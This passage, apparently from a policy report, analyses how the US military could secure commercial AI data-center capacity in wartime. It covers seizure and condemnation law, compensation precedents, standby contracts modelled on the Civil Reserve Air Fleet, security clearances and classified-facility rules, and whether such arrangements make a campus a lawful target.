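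In 1943, the government seized Pewee Coal's mine to avoid a strike and ran it for over five months with the company's own officials in charge. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the government argued that the seizure was only a formality. The Supreme Court disagreed and made the government pay $2,241.26 for losses caused by a wage increase that a federal board had ordered. Four justices would have held the government responsible for operating losses generally. Justice Reed, the fifth vote, agreed to the award only because the government's own order had caused the losses.

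### The bill for six months

Suppose the government lawfully took all of the example campus for half a year (4,380 hours), and the market price stayed at $2 per accelerator-hour, including power and staff.

500,000 accelerators × 4,380 hours = 2.19 billion accelerator-hours

2.19 billion × $2 = $4.38 billion

Part of that would cover running costs. At $100 a megawatt-hour, electricity comes to 20 cents an accelerator-hour, and staff and maintenance might cost another 10 cents. The government would pay these costs as they arose, leaving $1.70 an hour, or about $3.72 billion, as rent for the property. If finished halls rent for $150 a month per kilowatt, the developer's share of that rent is $900 million. The table also includes an allowance for the government ruining 1% of the accelerators, at $30,000 each.

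| Item | Paid to | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the accelerators and network | Cloud company | $2.82 billion |
| Use of the halls | Developer | $0.90 billion |
| Electricity | Developer | $0.44 billion |
| Staff and maintenance | Workers and contractors | $0.22 billion |
| Damage beyond ordinary wear | Cloud company | $0.15 billion |
| Total | | $4.53 billion |

Each extra dollar in the hourly price adds $2.19 billion to the compensation. The government would argue for a bulk discount, since nobody pays list price for 500,000 accelerators. The cloud company would argue for a premium, because it would have to move every customer out at once without knowing when they could return. *General Motors* supports the company, at least on moving costs. But if military buying had doubled the price, the company might not get the increase. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a requisitioned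 tugboat, the Court refused to make the government pay for value that its own wartime demand had created.

The cloud company could also claim compensation for customers it lost permanently. If the seized campus was its only one, it would be in the same position as the laundry. A company with 30 other campuses could serve many of its customers elsewhere, so its claim would be much weaker. The AI lab would probably get nothing for its interrupted contract, for the same reason the steel buyer got nothing in *Omnia*. If the government kept the lab's model weights and used them, the lab would have a separate claim, because trade secrets can count as property under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

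Seizing the campus wouldn't be cheaper per hour than ordering the same capacity, since both prices start from market rates, but the government could pay less at first. Under section 606, the President decides how much the owner is owed and asks Congress to appropriate it. An owner who rejects that amount gets 75% of it and must sue for anything more. If the President set the cloud company's compensation at $2 billion and the company believed it was owed $2.82 billion, it would receive $1.5 billion and have to sue for the other $1.32 billion, possibly for years.

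### Whether owning the land helps

Most of the seizure statutes apply in the same way on an Army base as in a business park.

| Law | What it would most likely reach on the example campus | Does owning the land help? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title II | Nothing, since Congress repealed it | No |
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The whole campus, if computing counts as "articles or materials" | No; it depends on who refused the order |
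| 10 U.S.C. 4882 | Probably nothing, unless computing counts as manufacturing | No |
| 47 U.S.C. 606 | Fiber links and network equipment | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 2663 | Halls and power plant | Yes, somewhat |
| IEEPA | Property with a foreign interest | No; security screening may leave fewer foreign owners |

Condemnation is the exception. The Army already owns the land, so it would only need to take the developer's lease and buildings. It could also show more easily that a power plant is necessary to an installation's "operational integrity" if the plant serves the base than if it is 50 miles away.

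Owning the land could also lower the price. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the government took over a building in Salt Lake City with several tenants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a tenant whose lease ended automatically on condemnation could recover nothing, while the others could claim the value of their remaining terms minus the rent they owed. As landlord, the Army could include a clause ending its data center leases on condemnation, and the developer might then lose its claim to the $900 million for the halls. Lenders would object to the clause for the same reasons they object to revocation. It wouldn't reduce the $2.82 billion for the accelerators and network, because the cloud company's right to its own equipment doesn't come from the lease.

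## Standby contracts modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet

A court may take years to decide what the government owes for a data center it has seized. A standby contract, in which the company agrees in peacetime to supply capacity in a crisis, could prevent much of that dispute. The US military has had such contracts with airlines since the 1950s, and several proposals would now copy them for computing.

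### How the Civil Reserve Air Fleet works

During the Soviet blockade of 1948 and 1949, US and British forces and some civilian airlines supplied West Berlin by air. President Truman then used the Defense Production Act to create a reserve of civilian aircraft. The Defense and Commerce departments set up the Civil Reserve Air Fleet (CRAF) in December 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021). The program's legal basis is the Act's allocation power, but airlines join voluntarily by contract. To join the international part of the fleet, an airline must be able to commit 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four complete crews for each one.

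In exchange, the military gives members preference for its everyday business. Members carried more than 90% of the military's passengers and 40% of its cargo in peacetime, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Still Delivering … After All These Years* (2024). They also have opportunities to deliver small packages and fly federal employees.

The military can call up the fleet in three stages. Stage I is for regional crises and disaster relief, Stage II for a major war and Stage III for national mobilization. The head of U.S. Transportation Command activates a stage with the approval of the Secretary of Defense. Airlines must then have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours, depending on the stage, according to Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. The airlines still operate and maintain their own aircraft, and they can refuse a mission because of the risk.

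Counts of the fleet vary. Defense Daily's *Increase In CRAF Planes Would Bolster USAF Airlift For Pacific, Paper Says* gives the Mitchell Institute's (2025) figure of about 450 aircraft, less than 7% of the more than 7,000 that US airlines have. The institute is an air power think tank that wants a larger reserve. General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, told the Senate in March 2026 that 29 airlines were under contract and that activation would provide 253 aircraft for flights between theaters of war (*Statement of General Randall Reed*, 2026). Reed's count probably leaves out short-range and domestic aircraft.

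### The call-ups of 1990, 2003 and 2021

The military first called up the fleet in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Stage I provided 17 passenger jets and 21 freighters. In January 1991, Stage II raised the totals to 77 passenger jets and 39 freighters. These aircraft and others that airlines volunteered flew more than 5,000 missions and carried over 60% of the troops and 25% of the cargo that traveled by air.

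Chenoweth (1993), in *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm*, concluded that the program worked but had many faults. Government insurance did not fully cover military flights. Some airlines had little experience with hazardous cargo, and ground crews sometimes built pallets that were the wrong size for the aircraft that arrived. Airline crews also had no secure way to talk to military controllers in the theater. A study by LMI, a research organization, found that the military had to activate a whole stage even when it needed only part of one, which sometimes left airlines' aircraft partly idle.

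The second call-up, for the invasion of Iraq, lasted from February to June 2003 and covered 47 passenger jets and no freighters. The third, for the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021, involved only 18 aircraft from six airlines. They carried evacuees onward from bases outside the country so military aircraft could concentrate on flights to and from Kabul. No president has used Stage III.

Since 2021 the military has relied on airlines to volunteer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Transportation Command gave the airlines classified briefings, and five of them agreed to help. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they typically landed five or six freighters a day in Poland. The program's manager said activation should be avoided because it disrupts the airlines' business. The power to call up aircraft may be useful mainly because it makes volunteering seem easier by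 comparison.

### Ships and satellites

The military has similar arrangements for shipping. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, cargo lines promise space on their ships. According to Reed, the agreement would supply over 95% of the sea capacity needed to keep forces supplied with dry cargo in a war. A companion agreement covers 18 tankers. Related programs pay some owners every year to keep their ships under the US flag, so sealift relies on direct payments as well as peacetime business.

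The Space Force announced its own version, the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, in July 2023. Davenport's *US Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve* suggests that it could cover satellite communications, the tracking of objects in orbit and rocket launches. This program is the most like a computing reserve because much of what it would buy is a service. A satellite company can give the military more bandwidth by giving other customers less, without handing over a satellite or moving its staff. Davenport also argues that commercial equipment is less likely to become obsolete because competition forces companies to keep investing. That applies even more to accelerators, which lose much of their value within a few years.

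### Proposals for a computing reserve

The federal government has already planned a computing reserve for scientists. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, published the plan as *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). It builds on a consortium that gave researchers supercomputer time during the COVID-19 pandemic. A working group that includes the Army has since worked on approving access in advance, according to NITRD, and held an exercise on two hypothetical disasters. Cohen and Patel (2025) point out in *A National Strategic Computing Reserve to Aid Disaster Response* that the difficult part is deciding who should get the machines. The reserve is for research and wouldn't by itself provide computing for classified military work.

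In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (The Hill, April 2026), Major Katherine Carroll, a Space Force fellow at Georgetown University, proposes contracts modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. They would let the military temporarily run classified work in commercial data centers under emergency conditions defined in advance. Software would control who could see the data and remove it afterward. Carroll worries that the armed forces could suddenly need thousands of accelerators to retrain AI models on classified data during a war. Stockpiling chips in classified data centers would leave expensive machines idle between crises and might still not provide enough.

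The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls its version a Strategic Compute Reserve. As in Carroll's plan, the government would negotiate access to commercial data centers in advance, but it would also secure and certify them in peacetime so that they could switch to classified work in a war. This would cost more before a war than Carroll's plan but require less trust in software.

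OpenAI wants the government to have its own reserve of computing power instead. In May 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to the leaders of Congress comparing "strategic compute" to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil. Lehane (2026) asks for computing that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control". The government would have machines ready for each new model, and companies wouldn't have to give up capacity in an emergency.

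The oil comparison is weak, as Lehane partly concedes by noting "distinctions". Unlike oil, which keeps for decades in a cavern, unused accelerator-hours cannot be stored. Agencies would sensibly use dedicated machines every day, leaving few free for a sudden surge. Lehane's proposal would therefore fix a permanent shortage better than a temporary one.

### Evidence of wartime demand

Much of the proposals' urgency comes from the 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. The military used the Maven Smart System, AI-supported software for finding targets and planning strikes, to help hit about 13,000 targets in 38 days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the number of users had quadrupled and that daily consumption of AI data had risen eightfold. Breaking Defense's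 *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) reported that classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next and that peak daily use rose by 4,425%, to about 20 billion tokens (small pieces of text, often parts of words).

These figures show very fast growth, but they required only modest computing. Suppose one accelerator serving many users at once can process 1,000 tokens a second, though the real figure varies widely with the model and the task.

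1,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds = 86.4 million tokens a day

20 billion ÷ 86.4 million ≈ 231 accelerators

The busiest day of the war would then have needed fewer than one in 2,000 of the accelerators on the example campus. Even if each accelerator were ten times slower, 2,300 would have been enough. Breaking Defense puts a heavy individual user at up to 250,000 tokens a day. Stanley wants to extend AI across a department of over 3 million users. If 3 million people each used 250,000 tokens a day, they would need about 8,700 accelerators, less than 2% of those on the campus.

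Token counts may miss other work, such as analyzing drone video, and AI agents working around the clock could use far more compute than people do. Retraining is a better argument for a large reserve. A job that takes 1,000 accelerators five weeks would take 10,000 of them three and a half days if it could be divided perfectly. That difference in speed is Carroll's strongest point, and it doesn't depend on the Maven figures.

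The Pentagon may also be short mostly of classified computing. In May, Stanley called compute a "bottleneck" and said the department wanted more at every classification level, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*. His testimony describes plans for government computing centers of 100 megawatts or more on federal land, beside new base power plants. While it builds them, the department is working with industry to use existing capacity. Ma (2026) reported in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general and dean of the Mitchell Institute, warned that a shortfall "could be catastrophic".

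Several of the people and companies warning of the shortage would gain from more spending. Stanley's department was asking Congress for nearly $30 billion. OpenAI would have additional secure machines on which to sell its models. Amazon has launched a cloud for contractors' secret work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*). CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, plans to run its service inside data centers accredited for classified work (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The shortage may still be real, but these interests give Amazon and CoreWeave a reason to prefer selling permanent classified capacity to pledging ordinary capacity for a war that may not happen.

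### Comparing airliners with accelerators

Airlines usually have some slack. In 2021 Delta supplied its three aircraft from its own reserve and expected no disruption to its schedule, according to AirInsight. Demand for flights also falls in a war, while demand for computing might rise as companies use AI to defend their networks. In the earlier priority-order example, only 20,000 of the campus's 500,000 accelerators were free. But much of the work running on the others can wait, because an AI lab can save a training run, stop it and resume weeks later from the same point.

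Accelerators are less interchangeable than aircraft. Almost any long-range airliner can carry soldiers, although military freight needs strong floors and suitable tie-downs. Software tuned for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of changes to run well on Google's or Amazon's. A large training job also needs thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network, so 50,000 on one campus can do work that the same number split among 50 cities can't. Running a finished model is much easier to spread across sites. A standby contract would therefore have to specify the number of chips, their type, and the network connecting them.

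The staffing rules would transfer fairly well. A week has 168 hours, so filling one job around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. That is close to the four crews the airlines keep for each aircraft. A contract could require the cloud company to employ these people and obtain their security clearances before a war. The company could offer retention bonuses to discourage resignations.

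For unclassified work, a data center could respond faster than an airline, because the cloud company could stop some customers' jobs and reassign the machines within hours. The comparison mostly fails for classified work. A pilot can fly a sealed crate without learning what is inside, but an accelerator has to process the data, and someone with enough control over the machine may be able to read it. Unless the company had prepared the halls and staff in advance, it probably could not meet a 72-hour deadline for classified work.

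Displaced customers would also have fewer alternatives than airline passengers, who can often be moved to a competitor's flight. If the government called up every large cloud company at once, all of them would be short of accelerators to replace the ones an AI lab had lost. The lab would want to know in advance how much capacity it could lose, and to pay less for that portion.

Companies' willingness to join would depend on what they got in return. *The Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (Chenoweth, 1990) described a conflict between keeping the fleet highly ready and keeping enough airlines in it. The Pentagon could copy the main incentive it gives airlines by reserving cloud business for companies that pledge capacity. It could do this in the successor to its $9 billion cloud contract, which it is now preparing. *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman,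 2026) reported that it wants bidders beyond the four largest companies. But the $9 billion covers several companies over several years, while the example campus alone could sell $8.76 billion of computing a year, so the incentive would work better on small cloud companies than on the largest ones.

Federal land may be a stronger incentive. After the Gulf War, the Air Force considered letting airlines share military airfields if they pledged aircraft, as Chenoweth reported in 1993. Land on an Army base, with room for a power plant and perhaps faster permits, is a similar offer. Standby contracts are therefore one kind of claim that owning the land helps the government secure, because the Army can ask for a pledge of compute before it signs the lease.

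### A three-stage clause for the example campus

The Army would need matching terms in three agreements. The lease would let the developer rent its halls only to a cloud company that had signed a standby contract with the Army. The standby contract would provide for the payments, because they would far exceed the $500,000 annual cap in section 2667. The cloud company's agreements with its customers would let it interrupt part of their work.

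The table shows possible terms. Each stage includes the accelerators from the one before.

| | Stage I | Stage II | Stage III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Regional crisis or disaster | Major war | National mobilization |
| Share of campus | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Accelerators | 10,000 | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Notice | 24 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Price per accelerator-hour | $2.00 | $2.30 | $2.60 |
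| Cost of 30 days | $14.4 million | $82.8 million | $280.8 million |

The cloud company could usually fill Stage I from its idle machines. Stage III would take about 130,000 accelerators from paying customers, so the company would get a week to move services that have to keep running. The $2 base price would be the average that other customers had paid over the previous 90 days, which would keep a wartime rush from inflating it. The 15% and 30% premiums would help pay for credits to displaced customers.

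The Army would also pay a standby fee in peacetime. If customers wanted a 5% discount, or 10 cents an hour, on capacity they might lose, the fee would have to cover

150,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $0.10 ≈ $131 million a year

Pledging only the 50,000 accelerators in Stage II would reduce the fee to about $44 million, a twentieth of the cost of renting them year-round. The fee is still large compared with the value of the land. If the Army accepted standby rights as rent, the $1.68 million due on undeveloped land would cover standby rights to about 1,900 accelerators, or year-round use of 96.

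A priority order for 50,000 accelerators over 90 days would cost the Army $216 million. Stage II would cost about $248 million, on top of years of standby fees. The extra money would pay for staff with clearances, a tested connection and terms settled in advance. The standby contract would also stay in force if Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse. While the Act was in force, the Army could put a priority rating on the activation order too, which would help protect the company from its customers' claims for damages.

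The Gulf War suggests further terms. The Army should be able to call up blocks of 1,000 accelerators instead of a whole stage, and it should ask for volunteers before activating anything. A yearly one-day drill with 1,000 accelerators would cost $48,000 at the base price and might reveal compatibility problems like the wrong-sized pallet.

The contract would need to address insurance carefully because commercial policies usually exclude war. At $30,000 each, the 50,000 accelerators in Stage II are worth $1.5 billion. An open-ended promise to replace them could violate the Antideficiency Act, but Public Law 85-804 lets the Defense Department indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. The company would want that indemnity in writing before it signed, especially if rival countries might count its pledged machines as part of US military strength.

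The AI lab's models would need a separate agreement. The lab could promise access to particular models for agreed uses, with a procedure for adding new ones. The Pentagon and Anthropic might still have failed to agree on autonomous weapons, but they would have discovered this before a war, when the Pentagon had time to choose another supplier.

### Antitrust protection under section 708

A cloud company can sign a standby contract by itself without raising an antitrust problem, but planning with competitors can raise one. If the government activated Stage III at campuses belonging to four companies, the companies might share figures on their free capacity and decide which of them would take each displaced customer, to keep hospitals and banks online. In ordinary times, competitors who divide up customers risk criminal prosecution.

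Section 708 of the Defense Production Act can protect such planning. The President or a delegate must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The government can then invite companies to write a voluntary agreement and more detailed plans of action for carrying it out. A federal official chairs the meetings, and the sponsoring agency keeps a full transcript. The Attorney General must also find, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An agreement can last up to five years, and the government can renew it.

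A company facing an antitrust suit can then defend itself by proving that it followed the agreement and the government's rules, unless it acted in order to break the antitrust laws. Section 708 also provides a defense against breach-of-contract claims if the main cause of the breach was something the company did in an emergency to carry out the agreement. This defense would help a cloud company whose older customer contracts didn't mention interruption.

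The sealift agreements use section 708 because shipping lines have to coordinate routes and space. A computing agreement could cover sharing information, moving customers and dividing the military's work among sites. Leaving prices to each company's own contract with the government would be safer, since the Attorney General would have trouble finding that competitors needed to set them together.

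These agreements take time to arrange. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's section 708 agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic took effect in August 2020, five months after the President declared a national emergency. If cloud companies began the process on the day a war started, they might still be negotiating when the military's first 90-day computing order ended.

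## From legal claim to usable computing power

The military could hold a valid order for 50,000 accelerators on the example campus and still have no work running on them weeks later. Before work can start, the cloud company has to move other customers off the machines, and the military has to load its own software and connect a network approved for its data. If the data is secret, officials must also approve the building and the people who work in it. Unclassified work could start within days, but secret work could take many months to start, even if the company is eager to help.

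### Files, keys and licenses

The cloud company can stop a customer's job in minutes, but the customer's files stay on the storage drives. Cloud companies usually encrypt those files, so deleting the encryption key makes them unreadable within seconds. Customers would want copies first. If the customers on a tenth of the campus store 50 petabytes (400,000 terabits) and the company can send out 1 terabit a second, copying the files would take about 4.6 days.

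400,000 terabits ÷ 1 terabit a second = 400,000 seconds ≈ 4.6 days

Encryption also limits what the government would gain from a seizure. Many customers hold their own keys, so an officer who took the AI lab's drives might be unable to read any model stored on them.

The accelerators will run without any customer's key, but assigning them work requires the cloud company's administrator accounts. The software that assigns the work may run at another of the company's sites. If the company withheld access, government technicians could wipe the servers and set them up again. A site with 50,000 accelerators, eight to a server, would have 6,250 servers. At 10 minutes per server, 20 technicians would need about 52 hours. Rebuilding the network that joins the servers would probably take weeks, because its settings are specific to that building.

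Software licenses are a smaller problem. Patent and copyright owners generally can't stop the federal government from using their work and can only sue it for payment. But a supplier could stop sending updates and providing technical support, which would cause problems within a month or two on machines this complicated.

### Approving a hall for secret work

The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets security rules for cloud companies and sorts military work into impact levels. Level 6 covers information up to Secret. A cloud service at that level must run on infrastructure that is entirely dedicated and separate from the company's other systems. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* adds that the rules require physical separation from customers outside the federal government. The Army therefore couldn't use 50,000 accelerators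 scattered across the campus for Secret work. It would need a hall or room with its own storage, network and control servers.

Approval has two steps. First, DISA decides whether the service is secure enough in general, which requires a sponsor within the Defense Department and an examination by an outside assessor. Then the official responsible for the particular military job must accept the risk of using the service for that job.

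The data hall must also meet federal security rules. eCFR's *Subpart E—Safeguarding* requires permanent walls, floor and ceiling for a room where classified material is stored in the open. Any vent or duct larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of office paper, needs bars, a grill, a sound baffle or an alarm. Data halls have many large ducts and pipes. For Secret material, someone must either inspect the room every four hours or respond to its alarm within 30 minutes.

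The company also needs a clearance, but it can't apply for its own. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a sponsor has to request one for it, and the responsible agency returned 67% of application packages as incomplete. The agency doesn't publish a processing time.

The best available figure for how long the whole process takes comes from AI companies that recently went through it. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to these companies, the military now gets them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. However, they were adding products to existing networks. A commercial hall that needs new walls, alarms and cables should take longer, unless the company did that work before the crisis.

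A source close to Palantir, a defense software company, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

The safeguarding rules provide two shortcuts that commanders could seek in wartime. Agency heads may use alternative protections when operations require them, so soldiers guarding the doors might substitute for unfinished alarms. They may also disclose classified information to uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life or in defense of the homeland. The agency must limit what it discloses and to how many people, and a federal body must keep physical custody of the information in all but the most extraordinary circumstances. This exception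 could let an uncleared engineer repair a cooling pump one night, but it is poorly suited to staffing a hall with uncleared workers for three months.

### Finding cleared staff

No federal rule requires clearances or background checks for people with access to AI data centers, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Most of the campus's engineers may therefore have neither when a war starts.

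A contractor's employee now waits an average of 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 for a Top Secret one, according to official figures reported by ClearanceJobs. More investigators would only partly help, because 117 of the 197 days come after the investigation, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance. Government-wide averages are lower but uncertain. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that an oversight council gave an average of 104 days for Secret clearances in one report and 92 for the same quarter in the next. Even at 92 days, an engineer who applied on the first day of a 90-day computing order would get a clearance after the order had ended.

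New staff may be able to start sooner. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, about 80% of workers under vetting can begin after a preliminary check. But permission to start a job isn't necessarily permission to see secrets. The fastest method is to borrow people who already have clearances, since moving one within the Defense Department takes up to two days. If a secret hall needed 20 people on duty around the clock, it would need

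20 × 4.2 = 84 people

A large cloud company with other government business could perhaps find 84 cleared employees, but a small one probably couldn't. Access to data at this level generally requires US citizenship, which LawAI, a research institute, found excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in the United States. LawAI also expects employers to resist lending staff in a crisis, when those people are most valuable to them, and suggests paying experts a retainer in peacetime.

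### Running a model and training one

Sensitive but unclassified work must reach the cloud through an approved military access point, and the DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024) tells military users to register the connection first. Secret work needs either a private link to SIPRNet (the military's secret network) or another approved encrypted circuit.

The amount of data the link has to carry depends on the job. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would transfer in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Retraining it might require 10 petabytes of drone video, which would take 93 days over the same link, so the Army would have to send the video on drives by road with a cleared courier.

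Training also creates a security problem that running a model mostly avoids. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems that keep secret documents in a walled-off library. A commercial model on a secure server reads only the documents that the user may see, and the system often deletes the exchange afterward. A model trained on the documents can absorb their contents and reveal them to anyone who asks in the right way. Intelligence agencies restrict each secret to the people who need it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now sells software for these library systems, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if agencies train a single model on everything.

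The Army would therefore have to treat a retrained model as secret and might need several versions for different groups of users. It would probably keep or destroy the drives when it left the hall, and the cloud company would want to be paid for them.

### The example campus over three months

Suppose fighting starts in the western Pacific, and the Army wants 50,000 accelerators on the example campus, partly to retrain a model on secret data. In both cases below:

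- The Defense Production Act is in force and the Army has money to pay.
- The President hasn't ordered national mobilization, and the electricity grid is working.
- The cloud company already has approval for sensitive unclassified work.

In the low case, the Army has arranged nothing in advance. It sends a DO-rated priority order, and the company takes the full 15 working days to accept. The company hands over its 20,000 idle accelerators a week later and the other 30,000 within a month of accepting. The Army spends the first four weeks adapting its software to the company's chips. Approval for secret work takes more than three months.

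In the high case, the Army receives 5,000 accelerators as rent, in a secure room that already has approval, cleared staff and a SIPRNet link. The Army's software is ready, and it also has the three-stage standby contract described earlier, with the Stage II accelerators in one hall of five rooms. Officials approve one of those rooms for secret work within a month and the other four within three months, with cleared staff from the company's other sites.

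The table shows how many accelerators could be running military jobs at each point.

| End of | Low: unclassified | Low: secret | High: unclassified | High: secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| First week | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| First month | 20,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Third month | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 55,000 |

On the first day, the government can get computing only through the rent and Stage I of the standby contract, both arranged in peacetime. Lawyers are still reviewing any priority order. The Army could close the gate and the President could perhaps cut the fiber links, but neither step would provide any computing.

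By the end of the first week, Stage II has taken effect. An emergency-preparedness order could also have forced an answer within hours, if this war qualified. The government could have seized the campus by then, with or without good legal authority. It would still need the administrator accounts, and replacing the operator could reopen approvals the company already had. DISA reviews a cloud service when its ownership changes and expects six months' notice.

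The first accelerators become available under the ordinary priority order in the fourth week. A DX-rated order could have made them available a week earlier. The American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so a real campus might have fewer than 20,000 idle machines. The Army could also have taken possession of the halls through condemnation by then, but without the chips.

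An allocation order could have reserved capacity across the industry by the third month. If the Army had instead revoked the lease under a wartime clause on the first day, it would only be about to receive the buildings at that point.

The military may not have enough work to fill the capacity shown in the table. By the earlier estimate, the Maven targeting system needed a few hundred accelerators on its busiest day in the Iran war, so the 5,000 in the secure room would be plenty for running models. They could also finish the five-week retraining job from the earlier example in as little as a week. In the low case, the Army couldn't start that job on the campus within three months, despite having ten times as many machines there.

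### The same crisis on private land

If the campus were on private land nearby, with the same companies, machines and power plant, the low case wouldn't change, because the Army is relying on a priority order, which works the same way anywhere.

In the high case, we assume that the cloud company has signed the same standby contract and that approving the pledged hall takes two months longer. The Army also no longer receives rent, so it loses the secure room, although it could have bought one under an ordinary contract.

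| End of | Base: secret | Private land: secret | Private land: unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 5,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| First week | 5,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| First month | 15,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Third month | 55,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The two months are a guess, but the base has some security advantages. DISA applies industrial-security rules to contractors' secret facilities off military premises, and a private hall on a base might avoid some of that process. The base has a fence, guards and perhaps an existing SIPRNet connection. With layered security of this kind, guards have 15 minutes instead of five to answer an alarm in an open room holding Top Secret material. Army analysts could work from secure rooms elsewhere on the base, and other agencies must generally accept an existing approval of those rooms at the same security level.

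Distance could reduce these benefits, especially at any Air Force site left outside the fence. Ralph Carrasco, a local opponent of the Fort Bliss project, complained to In These Times that the Army was putting the data center far from its soldiers.

Land also lets the Army bargain for a standby clause and emergency electricity. But supplying the base with electricity first could leave the Army with less computing power in a blackout, and a base lockdown could keep out the civilian engineers.

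Owning the land doesn't give the Army encryption keys, administrator accounts, cleared engineers or authority over the cloud company's customers. A private campus already operating a hall for secret work would be more useful in the first month than a campus on a military base without such a hall. Microsoft's secret cloud, for example, already has cleared staff and a direct connection to SIPRNet.

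### Whether companies would simply cooperate

Much of this legal detail would matter little if companies did whatever the Pentagon asked in a war, and there is decent evidence that many would. In May 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to put their AI on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). No company had received an order under the Defense Production Act to do so. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a classified deal within hours of Anthropic's formal designation as a supply-chain risk. Airlines likewise volunteered aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine. Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, because the military is a large customer.

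Anthropic's refusal is the main evidence on the other side. In February, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), and Pentagon officials said arguing with the company over individual uses was unworkable. The Pentagon then allowed six months to remove it. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought the alternatives were worse. OpenAI cooperated, but after a backlash from the public and its own employees, it added restrictions on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

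When ownership is divided, more companies can refuse the Army's requests. Suppose the Army needs prompt help from the developer, the cloud company, the AI lab and a chip supplier, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing.

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

The chance that at least one of the four causes a delay is then about one in three. This calculation assumes the four decisions are independent, which they wouldn't be. After an attack on American soil, all four would probably agree within hours. In an unpopular war, employees at several companies might object at once.

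On balance, the cooperation argument is convincing for ordinary computing, which the Army can buy from many companies at market rates. Even a willing company might want a priority order for the legal protection it provides. The argument is weaker for a particular AI model, since only one lab can supply it and that lab may care how the military uses it. The Pentagon has reduced the risk of depending on one lab by signing up more suppliers. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

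A cloud company's refusal might cause a shorter delay than the security process. Suppose the company in the low case rejects the order on day 21, and a judge takes three weeks to order it to comply, about as long as the first ruling took in the steel seizure case. The Army would have no accelerators at the end of the first month instead of 20,000, but it would still have all 50,000 by the end of the third month. Even if the company agreed on the first day, its uncleared engineers would have to wait more than six months for Secret clearances.

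## Whether a possible wartime claim makes a data center a lawful target

The arrangements that would supply the Army with working accelerators soonest, such as a secure room on the base and a signed standby contract, would also give an enemy evidence that the campus has a military role. In wartime, that evidence could help make the campus a lawful target. The government's general power to place priority orders is much weaker evidence, because it covers nearly every company in the country.

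### The test in Article 52(2)

Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows attacks only on military objectives. To count as one, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use". Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either test is civilian, and attacking it deliberately is unlawful.

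The Israeli legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under The Current*, explains the four terms. An object's nature is its built-in military character, as with a warship or a military computer center. Location covers ground that matters in itself, like a mountain pass, and things inside a military base. Use is an object's current function. Paris taxis, for example, became military objectives in September 1914, when the French army requisitioned them to carry troops to the Marne. Purpose is a country's intended future use of an object, so a possible wartime claim is most likely to become a reason for attack under this term.

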